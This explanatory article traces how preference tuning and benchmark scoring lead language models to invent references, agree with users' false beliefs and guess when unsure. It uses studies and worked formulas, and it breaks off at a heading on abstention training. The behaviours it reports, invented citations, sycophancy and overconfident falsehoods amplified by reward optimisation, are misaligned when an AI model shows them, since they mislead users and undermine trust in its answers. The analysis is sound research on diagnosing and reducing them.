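# Tuning language models by human preference or by social norms: why answers come out nearly right

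## How language models are tuned by human preference

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that build chatbots tune the model before releasing it, and much of this tuning relies on human judgement. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and developers train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

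Tuning by human preference makes answers more acceptable to the people who read them, but it does not make them true. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a published source that supports a sentence in an essay. The chatbot can give a real reference, invent one with authors, journal and year in the right places, or reply that it found none. Researchers disagree about why tuned models still invent references. Some blame the raters, who often see only how an answer looks, and others blame scoring rules under which a guess earns more than an admission of ignorance. A more philosophical camp holds that no norm applies to a word predictor. Others think developers should have trained models on social norms instead of preferences. All of these arguments depend on details of how the training works.

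### The base model

Training starts from a very large body of text, mostly from the web. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training adjusts the network's parameters to predict each token from the ones before it. A model with only this training is called a base model.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives examples of how a base model continues a prompt. He gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties, and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. The output reads like text from a web page. In another example, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" continues with questions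 about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because the line is likely to be part of a list of questions.

Millière (2025) argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that training has optimised such a model only to produce plausible-looking text given the text so far. The model might therefore respond to our user's request for a source with a second request, a forum thread or a bibliography entry. The entry may well be real, since most references people write down are real and the model has had practice predicting the famous ones. But the training objective has no separate term for whether the paper exists.

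### Supervised fine-tuning

Developers next collect requests paired with good answers and train the base model further on those. The objective is still to predict the next token, but only errors in predicting the answer count, so the model learns to write answers rather than requests. Special markers in the text show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers written by hired contractors. Their full procedure produced InstructGPT, whose answers raters preferred to GPT-3's. OpenAI said it trained the first ChatGPT by the same methods, with slight differences in data collection. Later datasets are much bigger. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained at this stage on about a million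 examples, most of them generated by other language models.

After supervised fine-tuning, a model answers questions instead of extending them. But it has learned by imitating a single given answer to each question, one token at a time. The data contains no bad answers and doesn't rank one decent answer above another. Comparing answers adds this information. It is also practical because, as Lambert points out, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

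### Learning a score from comparisons

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. There were 33,000 prompts, and each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. A preference label is one rater's record of which of two answers is better. Pairs of raters agreed about 73 percent of the time. When helpfulness to the user conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, raters put helpfulness first in labeling the training data. The researchers asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

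Nobody can have a human rate every answer during training, so the developers train a stand-in. They take a language model, swap its last layer for one that outputs a single number, and fit that number to the preference labels. This is the reward model. The link between its scores and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

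Here $x$ is the request, $A$ and $B$ are two answers to it, $A \succ B$ means that a rater prefers $A$ to $B$, and $r(x,A)$ is the score of answer $A$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The predicted chance that a rater picks $A$ is 50 percent if the two answers have the same score, 73 percent if $A$ scores one point higher, and 95 percent if it scores three points higher. The formula comes from a model in which each item has a hidden strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is proportional to that strength. The score $r$ is the logarithm of the strength, so the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that the first item wins.

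Developers fit the scores by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ averaged over all the labels. A pair that the reward model orders correctly by one point has a loss of 0.31. The same pair in the wrong order has a loss of 1.31, so training pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the rejected one's more strongly. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted only about 72 percent of the choices of the raters who had supplied their training data, and about 70 percent of the choices of raters whose choices were not in that data.

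Only the difference between scores enters the formula. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a given request changes no prediction, so the scores have no fixed zero and no level above which an answer counts as good. Lambert notes that the answer a rater chooses is often not correct. It was better than the alternative on the screen, perhaps because it was clearer or less wrong. Sometimes every answer in the comparison is wrong, as when a rater has to choose between two invented references. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model learns from human approval rather than from any ground truth about how desirable the answer was.

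### Training the model against the score

In the last stage, the language model answers new requests, the reward model scores each answer as a whole, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can repeat the cycle with new comparisons of the improved model's answers.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if the only goal is to maximize average reward, the best policy puts all its probability on the single top-scoring text, or on a handful of texts if there is a tie. This bad outcome would occur even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) raise a second concern, about imperfect rewards, in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The reward model is accurate only for texts like those it was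 fitted on, so its scores are unreliable when the language model produces very different texts.

So developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. The quantity to maximise is the average score minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \times \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

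On the left, $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the ideally tuned model gives answer $y$ to request $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gave that answer before this stage. Korbak and colleagues take the base model as that starting point, while InstructGPT and most practical recipes use the model after supervised fine-tuning. The score $r(x,y)$ comes from the reward model. The strength of the penalty is $\beta$. The larger it is, the closer the model stays to its starting point, even where moving away would raise the reward. The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, one divides the right-hand side by its sum over all possible answers to the request.

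The constant drops out when one compares two answers:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi^*(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,A) - r(x,B)}{\beta}\right)$$

When $\beta$ is 1, the last factor is the odds, under the Bradley-Terry model, that a rater prefers $A$ to $B$. If the starting model gives $A$ and $B$ equally often and raters favour $A$ three to one, the tuned model gives $A$ three times as often as $B$. With $\beta$ at one half, it gives $A$ nine times as often. Korbak and colleagues interpret this tuning as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

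The ideal solution preserves the original odds between two answers with equal scores, however long the training runs. It never reduces an answer's probability to zero if the starting model gave it some, though the probability can get very close, and it never produces an answer that the starting model would never have written. The actual network only approximates this solution and may be unable to represent it exactly.

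### Other methods with the same target

Rafailov and colleagues solved the second formula for the reward, which gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, plus a term that depends only on the request. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which depends only on differences between rewards. The result is a loss that developers can apply directly to the language model using the preference labels, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. This method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the same derivation. DPO is much simpler than RLHF but aims at the same optimum.

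With AI feedback, a language model compares the two answers, sometimes using written principles as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, and its choices replace some or all of the human labels. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more and an AI label less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, and that AI labels are the reverse. The score is then fitted to the model's choices, using the same mathematics.

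Preference tuning is now one of several training stages. Tülu 3 went through a round of preference tuning on about a million pairs, then a short round of training on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Leading developers run many such rounds and publish few details, and the stages with checkable answers have taken up a growing share of the computing. Developers still rely largely on preferences to tune tone and responses to open-ended requests, where no program can check the result.

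### Three senses of a right answer

An answer can be right in at least three senses, and an answer to the request for a source can be right in one sense but not another. An answer is *plausible* if it is likely as text, *appropriate* if it is acceptable to those who judge it, and *correct* if it is true of the world or meets the real standard of the task. To be correct here, the answer must name a work that exists and supports the user's sentence.

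An invented reference can be highly plausible because its form is entirely typical, and a rater who does not look it up may also find it appropriate, even though it is incorrect. A reply that the search found nothing may be correct but disappoint a rater who wanted a reference. A reference to a real paper can also be incorrect, because the paper may have nothing to do with the claim.

The second formula shows how these interact, here with made-up numbers. Before preference tuning, the model invents a reference 60 percent of the time, gives a real and relevant one 30 percent of the time, and says it found none 10 percent of the time. $\beta$ is 1. In the first case, raters don't check references, and they score any reference 1 and "none found" 0. In the second, they check, and score an invented reference −1 instead.

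| Answer | Before tuning | Tuned, raters do not check | Tuned, raters check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | 60% | 64% | 19% |
| Real reference | 30% | 32% | 72% |
| "None found" | 10% | 4% | 9% |

Without checking, invented references still outnumber real ones two to one, as they did before tuning. Tuning has only removed the admission that there was no reference to give. With checking, the results are much better, but about one answer in five is still an invention. Halving $\beta$ would reduce that to about 3 percent.

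The table is a limited guide because it treats one request in isolation, whereas training a real network on one request can also affect its answers to others. If raters catch made-up facts elsewhere, the model may become less prone to make up references too. Experiments are needed to measure how much this happens. The formula has no separate term for correctness, which affects the result only through the starting probabilities or the scores.

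### Preferences, conventions, norms and sanctions

A preference is one person's ranking of one option above another. RLHF infers preferences from people's choices, an approach that Casper and colleagues trace to revealed preference theory in economics. A convention is a regularity that people follow because others do, even though another would have worked as well, such as putting the year after the author's name in a citation.

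A social norm is a shared expectation about conduct that people enforce with sanctions. A sanction is any penalty that others impose for breaking the norm, from silence to punishment. Scholars expect each other to cite only works that exist, and someone who breaks this norm may lose marks, a publication or colleagues' trust in their footnotes. Citation depends on this norm, which an invented reference breaks even if it follows every citation convention.

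Preference tuning also involves norms. Millière lists norms of speech that people would want a chatbot to meet, including cooperation, civility and honesty, and he describes raters as comparing answers by how well they adhere to norms the developers have selected. But the label used to train the reward model records only which answer the rater preferred. A rater who rejects a reference because it was invented and one who rejects a reference because it was in the wrong format produce the same label.

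## The view that raters reward answers that look right

One explanation for invented references is that raters unknowingly rewarded them by picking whichever answer looked more helpful. On this view, the training worked as designed, and the problem was in the raters' labels.

### What a label leaves out

Each preference label covers a whole answer. Suppose one answer has five clear, accurate sentences and ends with an invented reference, while another rambles but contains nothing false. A rater may reasonably prefer the first. The label then counts in favour of everything in that answer, including the reference, and nothing in the data records that the reference is false. If good answers often include references, a reward model fitted to such labels may well learn to score any reference highly.

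Many raters would not notice the false part of an answer. Casper and colleagues point out that developers often pay raters per example, which encourages haste, and that knowledge workers increasingly hand their work to chatbots. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that raters short of time judge answers by superficial features, and that raters who must choose while unsure may record a choice that isn't a preference.

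A comparison also doesn't record how much better one answer is than the other. Casper and colleagues give an example with two kinds of action, A and B. Raters always see that A is worth 1. B is worth 10, but raters recognise this only 40 percent of the time and otherwise think B is worthless. Comparisons then favour A by 60 to 40, although B is worth far more on average. An honest "I found no such source" is plausibly like B. It is very valuable to a user who would otherwise have cited a fake source, but a rater sees that value only after looking up the fake.

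*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) extends this into a general criticism of RLHF. It draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between liars, who must keep track of the truth to hide it, and bullshitters, who don't care what is true. DeVilling argues that a reward based on raters' impressions makes a model like the bullshitter, because the model scores well for seeming sincere and well informed whether or not there is evidence for what it says. The paper's examples include invented citations.

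DeVilling also argues that calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right, would not fix this. A model that assigns 70 percent confidence to each of fifty answers and gets 35 right is perfectly calibrated, but if it states all fifty flatly, the reader cannot tell that 15 are wrong. DeVilling wants training to reward a match between how firmly a model asserts something and how good its evidence is, but concedes that nobody yet has a good way to measure the quality of the evidence.

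The paper is conceptual and reports no new data. Its claim that truth has no effect on the reward is also too strong, because studies of raters find that they penalise falsehood, though less than one would hope.

### Raters and assertive text

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, estimated how much each of ten kinds of error lowered raters' overall scores for a text. Crowdworkers checked 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models, for these errors. A different group rated the same texts for overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked.

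Refusing to answer lowered the rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. In our example of a request for a source, raters may therefore prefer an invented reference, which is a factual error, to "I found none", which looks a lot like a refusal. Part of the reason may be that factual errors take work to check. Crowdworkers agreed closely about whether a text was a refusal (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well about whether it contained a factual error (0.64).

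In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write either cautiously or assertively, and collected ratings of 1,500 outputs. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples for each error type themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, and missed more in assertive text. They reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious outputs were shorter and made fewer claims.

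Assertiveness and perceived quality had a correlation of 0.68. That figure alone doesn't show that raters were fooled, since better answers may sound more confident. The researchers also weren't neutral judges of their own hypothesis, and the models date from 2023. But the result for cautious text is hard to explain away, because the crowdworkers' ranking conflicted with the researchers' own count of errors.

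A confident tone is a real but weak clue that an answer is right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0 percent of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2 percent. But 75.3 percent of the wrong answers carried no hedge, so a rater who went by tone alone would accept most of the errors.

### Raters and agreement

Raters also favour answers that agree with the user. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the source of sycophancy in hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset of human comparisons. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then fitted a regression to predict raters' choices from those features. The regression correctly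 predicted 71.3 percent of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. Truthfulness also raised the chance.

The same researchers then tested harder cases, using 266 common misconceptions. For each, they wrote or generated a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a convincing answer that agreed with the misconception. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred the agreeing answer to the bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually preferred the explained correction to the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the agreeing answer 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers without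 internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive because each was the top-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so these results are better evidence of what heavy optimisation could find than of what happens in ordinary labelling.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets with a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. Preference data therefore does not teach flattery across the board. The pressure to agree depends on the topic, the claim and the labelling instructions.

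This matters for references because a user who asks for a source usually assumes that one exists. A model that supplies one goes along with the user instead of contradicting them by saying "I found none."

### How stable the judgements are

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, also questions whether raters have firm reasons for their choices. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf. After four of the 20 choices, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had picked it, and asked them to explain why. They failed to report the switch in 91 percent of cases, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant chose an answer linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, but when shown the rejected answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, praised it as specific and accurate.

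Psychologists call this choice blindness. It is easy to read too much into the result, since the switch came after the choice and didn't affect the original labels. Participants also couldn't see the two answers side by side when they wrote their explanations. The experiment does suggest that people make many choices for reasons too weak to remember a moment later, and that asking raters to justify their choices afterwards is a poor check on quality.

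Wu also trained reward models on hh-rlhf after flipping some of the labels at random. Flipping about one label in six halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers in the smaller model, while the larger one took about one in three. Accuracy on held-out pairs, the usual test of a reward model, hardly changed. The smaller model lost 0.9 percentage points with 10 percent of labels flipped. Developers who rely on accuracy could therefore fail to notice that the gap had shrunk.

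Random labelling mistakes only shrink the gap between two answers. If raters favour an invented reference 60 to 40 and someone then flips 30 percent of the labels at random, the preference falls to 54 to 46 but does not reverse. The labels can therefore explain why tuned models invent references only if they are biased towards them.

### How training magnifies a lean

The leanings found so far are modest, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how modest leanings can have large effects. The paper is about agreement with a user's false belief, but the first part of its mathematics applies to any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, including inventing a reference.

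Let $g$ be 1 if an answer shows the unwanted behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p$ be the share of such answers before preference tuning. As before, $r$ is the score and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. (Shapira and colleagues use $\beta$ for the reciprocal of this, so that a larger value means stronger optimisation.) The ideally tuned model multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so the share of unwanted answers changes by

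$$\Delta = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the unwanted answers, $m_0$ is its average over the rest, and $Z$ is its average over all answers. The covariance is over answers from the starting model. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive, which means unwanted answers have a larger average weight than the others.

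Suppose a user asks for a source and no suitable one exists. The starting model invents a reference 20 percent of the time and otherwise replies that it found none. Raters prefer the invented reference 60 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.405$.

Let $\beta$ be 0.1, a weak penalty. Tuning multiplies the odds of an invented reference by $e^{0.405/0.1} = 1.5^{10}$, or about 58. The odds rise from 0.25 (20 to 80) to about 14.4, so the tuned model invents a reference about 94 percent of the time. The formula above gives the same result. With $m_1 = 57.7$, $m_0 = 1$ and $Z = 12.3$, the share rises from 20 percent by about 74 percentage points. If raters check the references and the preference reverses to 40 to 60, tuning divides the odds by 58 instead, and the share of invented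 references falls to about 0.4 percent.

| Raters' preference, invention to admission | Inventions after tuning, $\beta = 1$ | Inventions after tuning, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 27% | 94% |
| 51 to 49 | 21% | 27% |
| 50 to 50 | 20% | 20% |
| 40 to 60 | 14% | 0.4% |

Optimisation magnifies any preference in the labels. If raters favoured one kind of answer by 56 to 44, about the size of the largest single-feature effect in Sharma and colleagues' data, optimisation at $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the odds of the favoured answer by eleven.

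The factor $p(1-p)$ keeps the effect small when the starting model almost never shows the behaviour, because there is little to amplify. Shapira and colleagues say that confident knowledge effectively removes the effect. This holds under weak optimisation, but in the strongly optimised example, a model that started out inventing one answer in a thousand would still end up inventing about one in eighteen.

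### From biased comparisons to a biased score

When optimisation is weak, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, so the condition simplifies. The behaviour becomes more common if the unwanted answers have a higher average score than the others. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between the two averages the mean reward gap.

Only mixed pairs, which contain one unwanted answer and one acceptable one, can produce such a gap. Comparing two invented references, for example, does not raise the reward for inventing a reference above the reward for admitting to not having one. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly, the mean reward gap is positive if and only if the log odds that raters prefer the unwanted answer, averaged over all mixed pairs, are positive.

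The average log-odds can be negative even when raters prefer the unwanted answer in most pairs. Suppose raters compare each of ten invented references with an admission. They prefer six of the references by 60 to 40, but the other four are so clumsy that raters reject them 99 to 1. The log-odds are 0.405 for each of the six and −4.6 for each of the four. They average about −1.6 because the four strong rejections outweigh the six mild preferences.

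Real choices never fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so Shapira and colleagues also prove a version of their result that allows for some error. If all the probabilities lie between 10 and 90 percent, a lean of 0.405 guarantees a positive gap as long as the fitted model's average error on mixed pairs stays below about 3.6 percentage points.

Researchers tested the theory by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. They then used best-of-N selection, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Increasing N made agreement more common on prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average score, and less common on the others.

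This is good evidence that the bias exists and that selection amplifies it, as predicted. It also weakens the cruder versions of the complaint about raters, because on most prompts the scores favoured the correction, and optimising harder made the model less sycophantic. But the experiment measured agreement with false beliefs, so the same 30 to 40 percent may not apply to invented references.

### The agreement penalty

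Shapira and colleagues propose a repair that leaves the labels alone. During training, developers subtract a fixed amount $\lambda$ from the score of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. The authors look for the tuned model that is no more sycophantic than the starting model and otherwise as close as possible to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. They prove that there is exactly one, and that it corresponds to the penalty

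$$\lambda = \max\big\{0,\; \beta \ln (m_1/m_0)\big\}$$

If the same penalty applied to inventions in the worked example, $\lambda$ would be 0.405, exactly the gap the raters created. Subtracting it would bring inventions back to 20 percent but no lower, because the penalty is only meant to stop tuning from increasing them.

Developers can't compute a separate penalty for every request, so the practical version uses one value for all requests. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model this way, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. The method also needs a reliable detector of the unwanted behaviour, and a model under training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. For invented references, the detector would have to distinguish real works from nonexistent ones, and anyone who had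 such a detector could simply show its output to the raters.

### Better raters and finer labels

The obvious remedy is better labels, and a simple calculation supports it. Suppose raters who don't look up a reference prefer an invented one 70 to 30, and raters who do look it up always reject it. If one rater in seven checks, the labels favor invention 60 to 40. If three in seven check, the labels oppose it 60 to 40. At $\beta = 0.1$, that change cuts the rate of invention from 94 percent to 0.4 percent, even though most raters still don't check.

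To reduce this bias, Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained, well-motivated raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends rating each quality separately, instructing raters to put accuracy before fluency, and offering an "unsure" option. Other researchers have collected labels for individual passages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that it would also help to have someone other than the requester judge the answers, since people may favour answers that share their own misconceptions.

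*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a protocol with several of these features, used to audit models' outputs rather than to train the models. The raters had degrees in science or engineering, saw the correct answer next to the two candidates, and judged correctness before style. They could also declare a tie or call both answers bad. A rater working this way would easily spot an invented reference. But someone must already have done the hard work of finding the correct answer.

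Casper and colleagues separate the problems that better practice can fix, such as haste and inattention, from those it can't. They put tasks that people judge badly even under good conditions in the second group, citing a study in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. They also include the trade-off between cost and quality in this group, because every budget is finite.

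A rater can usually find out whether a cited paper exists by searching for it. Checking whether the paper supports the user's sentence is harder, because the rater has to read it. A careful rater may need most of a day to check an answer with thirty references, and the developer could buy many quick labels for the same money.

Finer labels have a weakness too, because splitting one question into ten doesn't stop raters' general impression of an answer from affecting their specific ratings. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different request. The instructions told raters to judge factual accuracy in absolute terms, so the mismatch should not have affected that rating. Raters still marked these answers as less factual.

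Replacing people with language models doesn't obviously help either. Wu tested fifteen models with a version of the switch experiment. Nine almost never accepted a false report of their own earlier choice. But among the thirteen models properly tested on a request to reconsider, the median model changed its choice 91 percent of the time when the experimenter said the other answer was much better. This may matter less in practice, since judges in a labelling pipeline aren't normally challenged on their choices, but a model that changes its choice so easily might also be influenced by an opinion in the text it is judging.

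The most serious difficulty is that checking may catch some inventions reliably and others hardly ever. In the earlier case, raters reject four in ten inventions by 99 to 1 and prefer the other six by 60 to 40. Over all comparisons they choose the invention only 36 percent of the time, which is lower than the 40 percent in the example above where tuning nearly eliminated inventions. Here, with $\beta$ at 1, tuning reduces inventions only slightly, from 20 to 18 percent. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it raises them to about 90 percent, and nearly all of those are the kind that raters fail to catch. These results assume that the reward model can distinguish convincing inventions from clumsy ones, which may not always be true. If it can, a developer would see raters reject most inventions while the model learned to produce the ones they miss.

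## The view that scoring rewards guessing, and that better rewards repair it

Even raters who caught every invented reference could train a model to guess. Suppose they award one point for a real reference and none for an invented one or for the reply "I found none". A model with only partial information about a paper loses no points by guessing the reference, and might gain one.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology blame this kind of scoring for plausible falsehoods, commonly called hallucinations. They argue that a base model makes errors about facts it has rarely seen, and that developers then judge later versions by tests on which guessing scores higher than admitting ignorance.

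### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

No pattern connects names to birthdays, so a model has to learn each one from its training text. A method due to Alan Turing estimates how often a birthday will be missing from that text. Suppose the text states many people's birthdays, and a fifth of these statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then about a fifth of any further statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays the text left out. A base model that imitates the source well will make statements about such people equally often. It has to guess each of their birthdays from 365 dates, so it should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

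In an idealised setting with arbitrary facts and error-free training text, Kalai and colleagues prove that the following holds with probability at least 99 percent:

$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the share of training examples whose fact appears in no other example, $E$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and $N$ is the number of examples. For birthdays, $2/E$ is about half a percentage point. The next term is about 12 points with a million examples and 1.5 points with a hundred million. So if there are a hundred million examples, $s$ is 20 percent and $\delta$ is zero, the base model errs at least about 18 percent of the time.

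The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It compares the total probability that the model gives to the texts it rates as likely with how often those texts occur. Ordinary pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because a model that gave these texts too much total probability could reduce its loss by lowering it. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but its $\delta$ would be large. The bound therefore applies to base models and does not make hallucination inevitable after further training.

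A more general theorem relates a base model's errors in writing to its errors in judging whether statements are valid. The model is treated as judging a statement valid if it gives the statement more than a certain probability. Apart from small corrections, its error rate when writing is at least twice its error rate when classifying an even mix of valid statements and random errors. A model will therefore produce false birthdays if it can't tell them from true ones, but it can mostly avoid misspellings if it recognises correct spelling.

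A citation's format follows a pattern that the training text repeats millions of times, but no such pattern determines who published which paper in which year. A base model would probably get the format right and the details wrong when citing a paper that the training text mentions only once.

### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks. Nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstention. On the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may score below a fair answer with invented details. Under right-or-wrong marking, a guess has some chance of earning a point and an abstention has none, so a model maximizes its expected score by never abstaining.

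A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature*. It gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, yet o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy.

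Tests don't change a model's parameters, so this part of the argument depends on developers using test scores to choose data, methods and models. They surely do, but the paper does not measure how much guessing this causes. More direct evidence comes from training with verifiable rewards, which are based on checking an answer instead of asking a rater's opinion. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". Averaged over four benchmarks, with no documents to consult, right answers rose from 32.1 to 36.7 percent, wrong answers rose from 53.1 to 63.3 percent, and abstentions disappeared.

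### A price for wrong answers

The proposed repair is to choose a confidence threshold $t$ and state it in the question. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. Suppose a model is 60 percent sure of a reference. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 and the expected score is $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, so the model should abstain. Under ordinary scoring it expects 0.6 and should guess. (The 2025 paper prints the cost at this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.)

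| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score when 60% sure | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Guess |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea, and the American SAT once did it. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty and that established benchmarks should adopt such penalties, since developers largely ignore specialised hallucination tests. No single penalty suits every use, because a wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry does more harm than one about an acronym. Stating the penalty lets a model guess in a quiz and decline to answer where errors do more harm.

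The *Nature* version tests whether such scoring would reward a better method. The method has a model answer each question twice and abstain if it judges that the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer who went by accuracy would have rejected it. When the penalty was stated in the question, all four models tested scored higher with the method than without it, at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. This is good evidence that stated penalties change which method scores higher, but not that developers will change their tests.

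### How recent models score

Kalai and colleagues tested four models from 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. The models abstained more as the stated penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not enough. Without the added method, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three in four of the answers a model gave were right. The tests used default settings and did not equalise costs, so the results don't rank the models fairly.

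These results support the view that scoring rewards guessing, but they also suggest that new instructions are not enough, because the models were told the penalty and still answered too often. A model also has to estimate its chance of being right and act on that estimate.

The website Live in the Future reports hallucination rates for models released in 2026 on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. Of the questions a model did not answer correctly, the hallucination rate is the share it answered wrongly instead of abstaining. The rate was 86 percent for GPT-5.5, 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures come from a secondary source and need caution, and newer models have since appeared. The site also gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57 percent. If both figures are right, it answered about 37 percent of all questions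 wrongly and abstained on about 6 percent. It would then score about +20 per hundred questions with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, and about −54 with a penalty of 3.

### Training models to abstain

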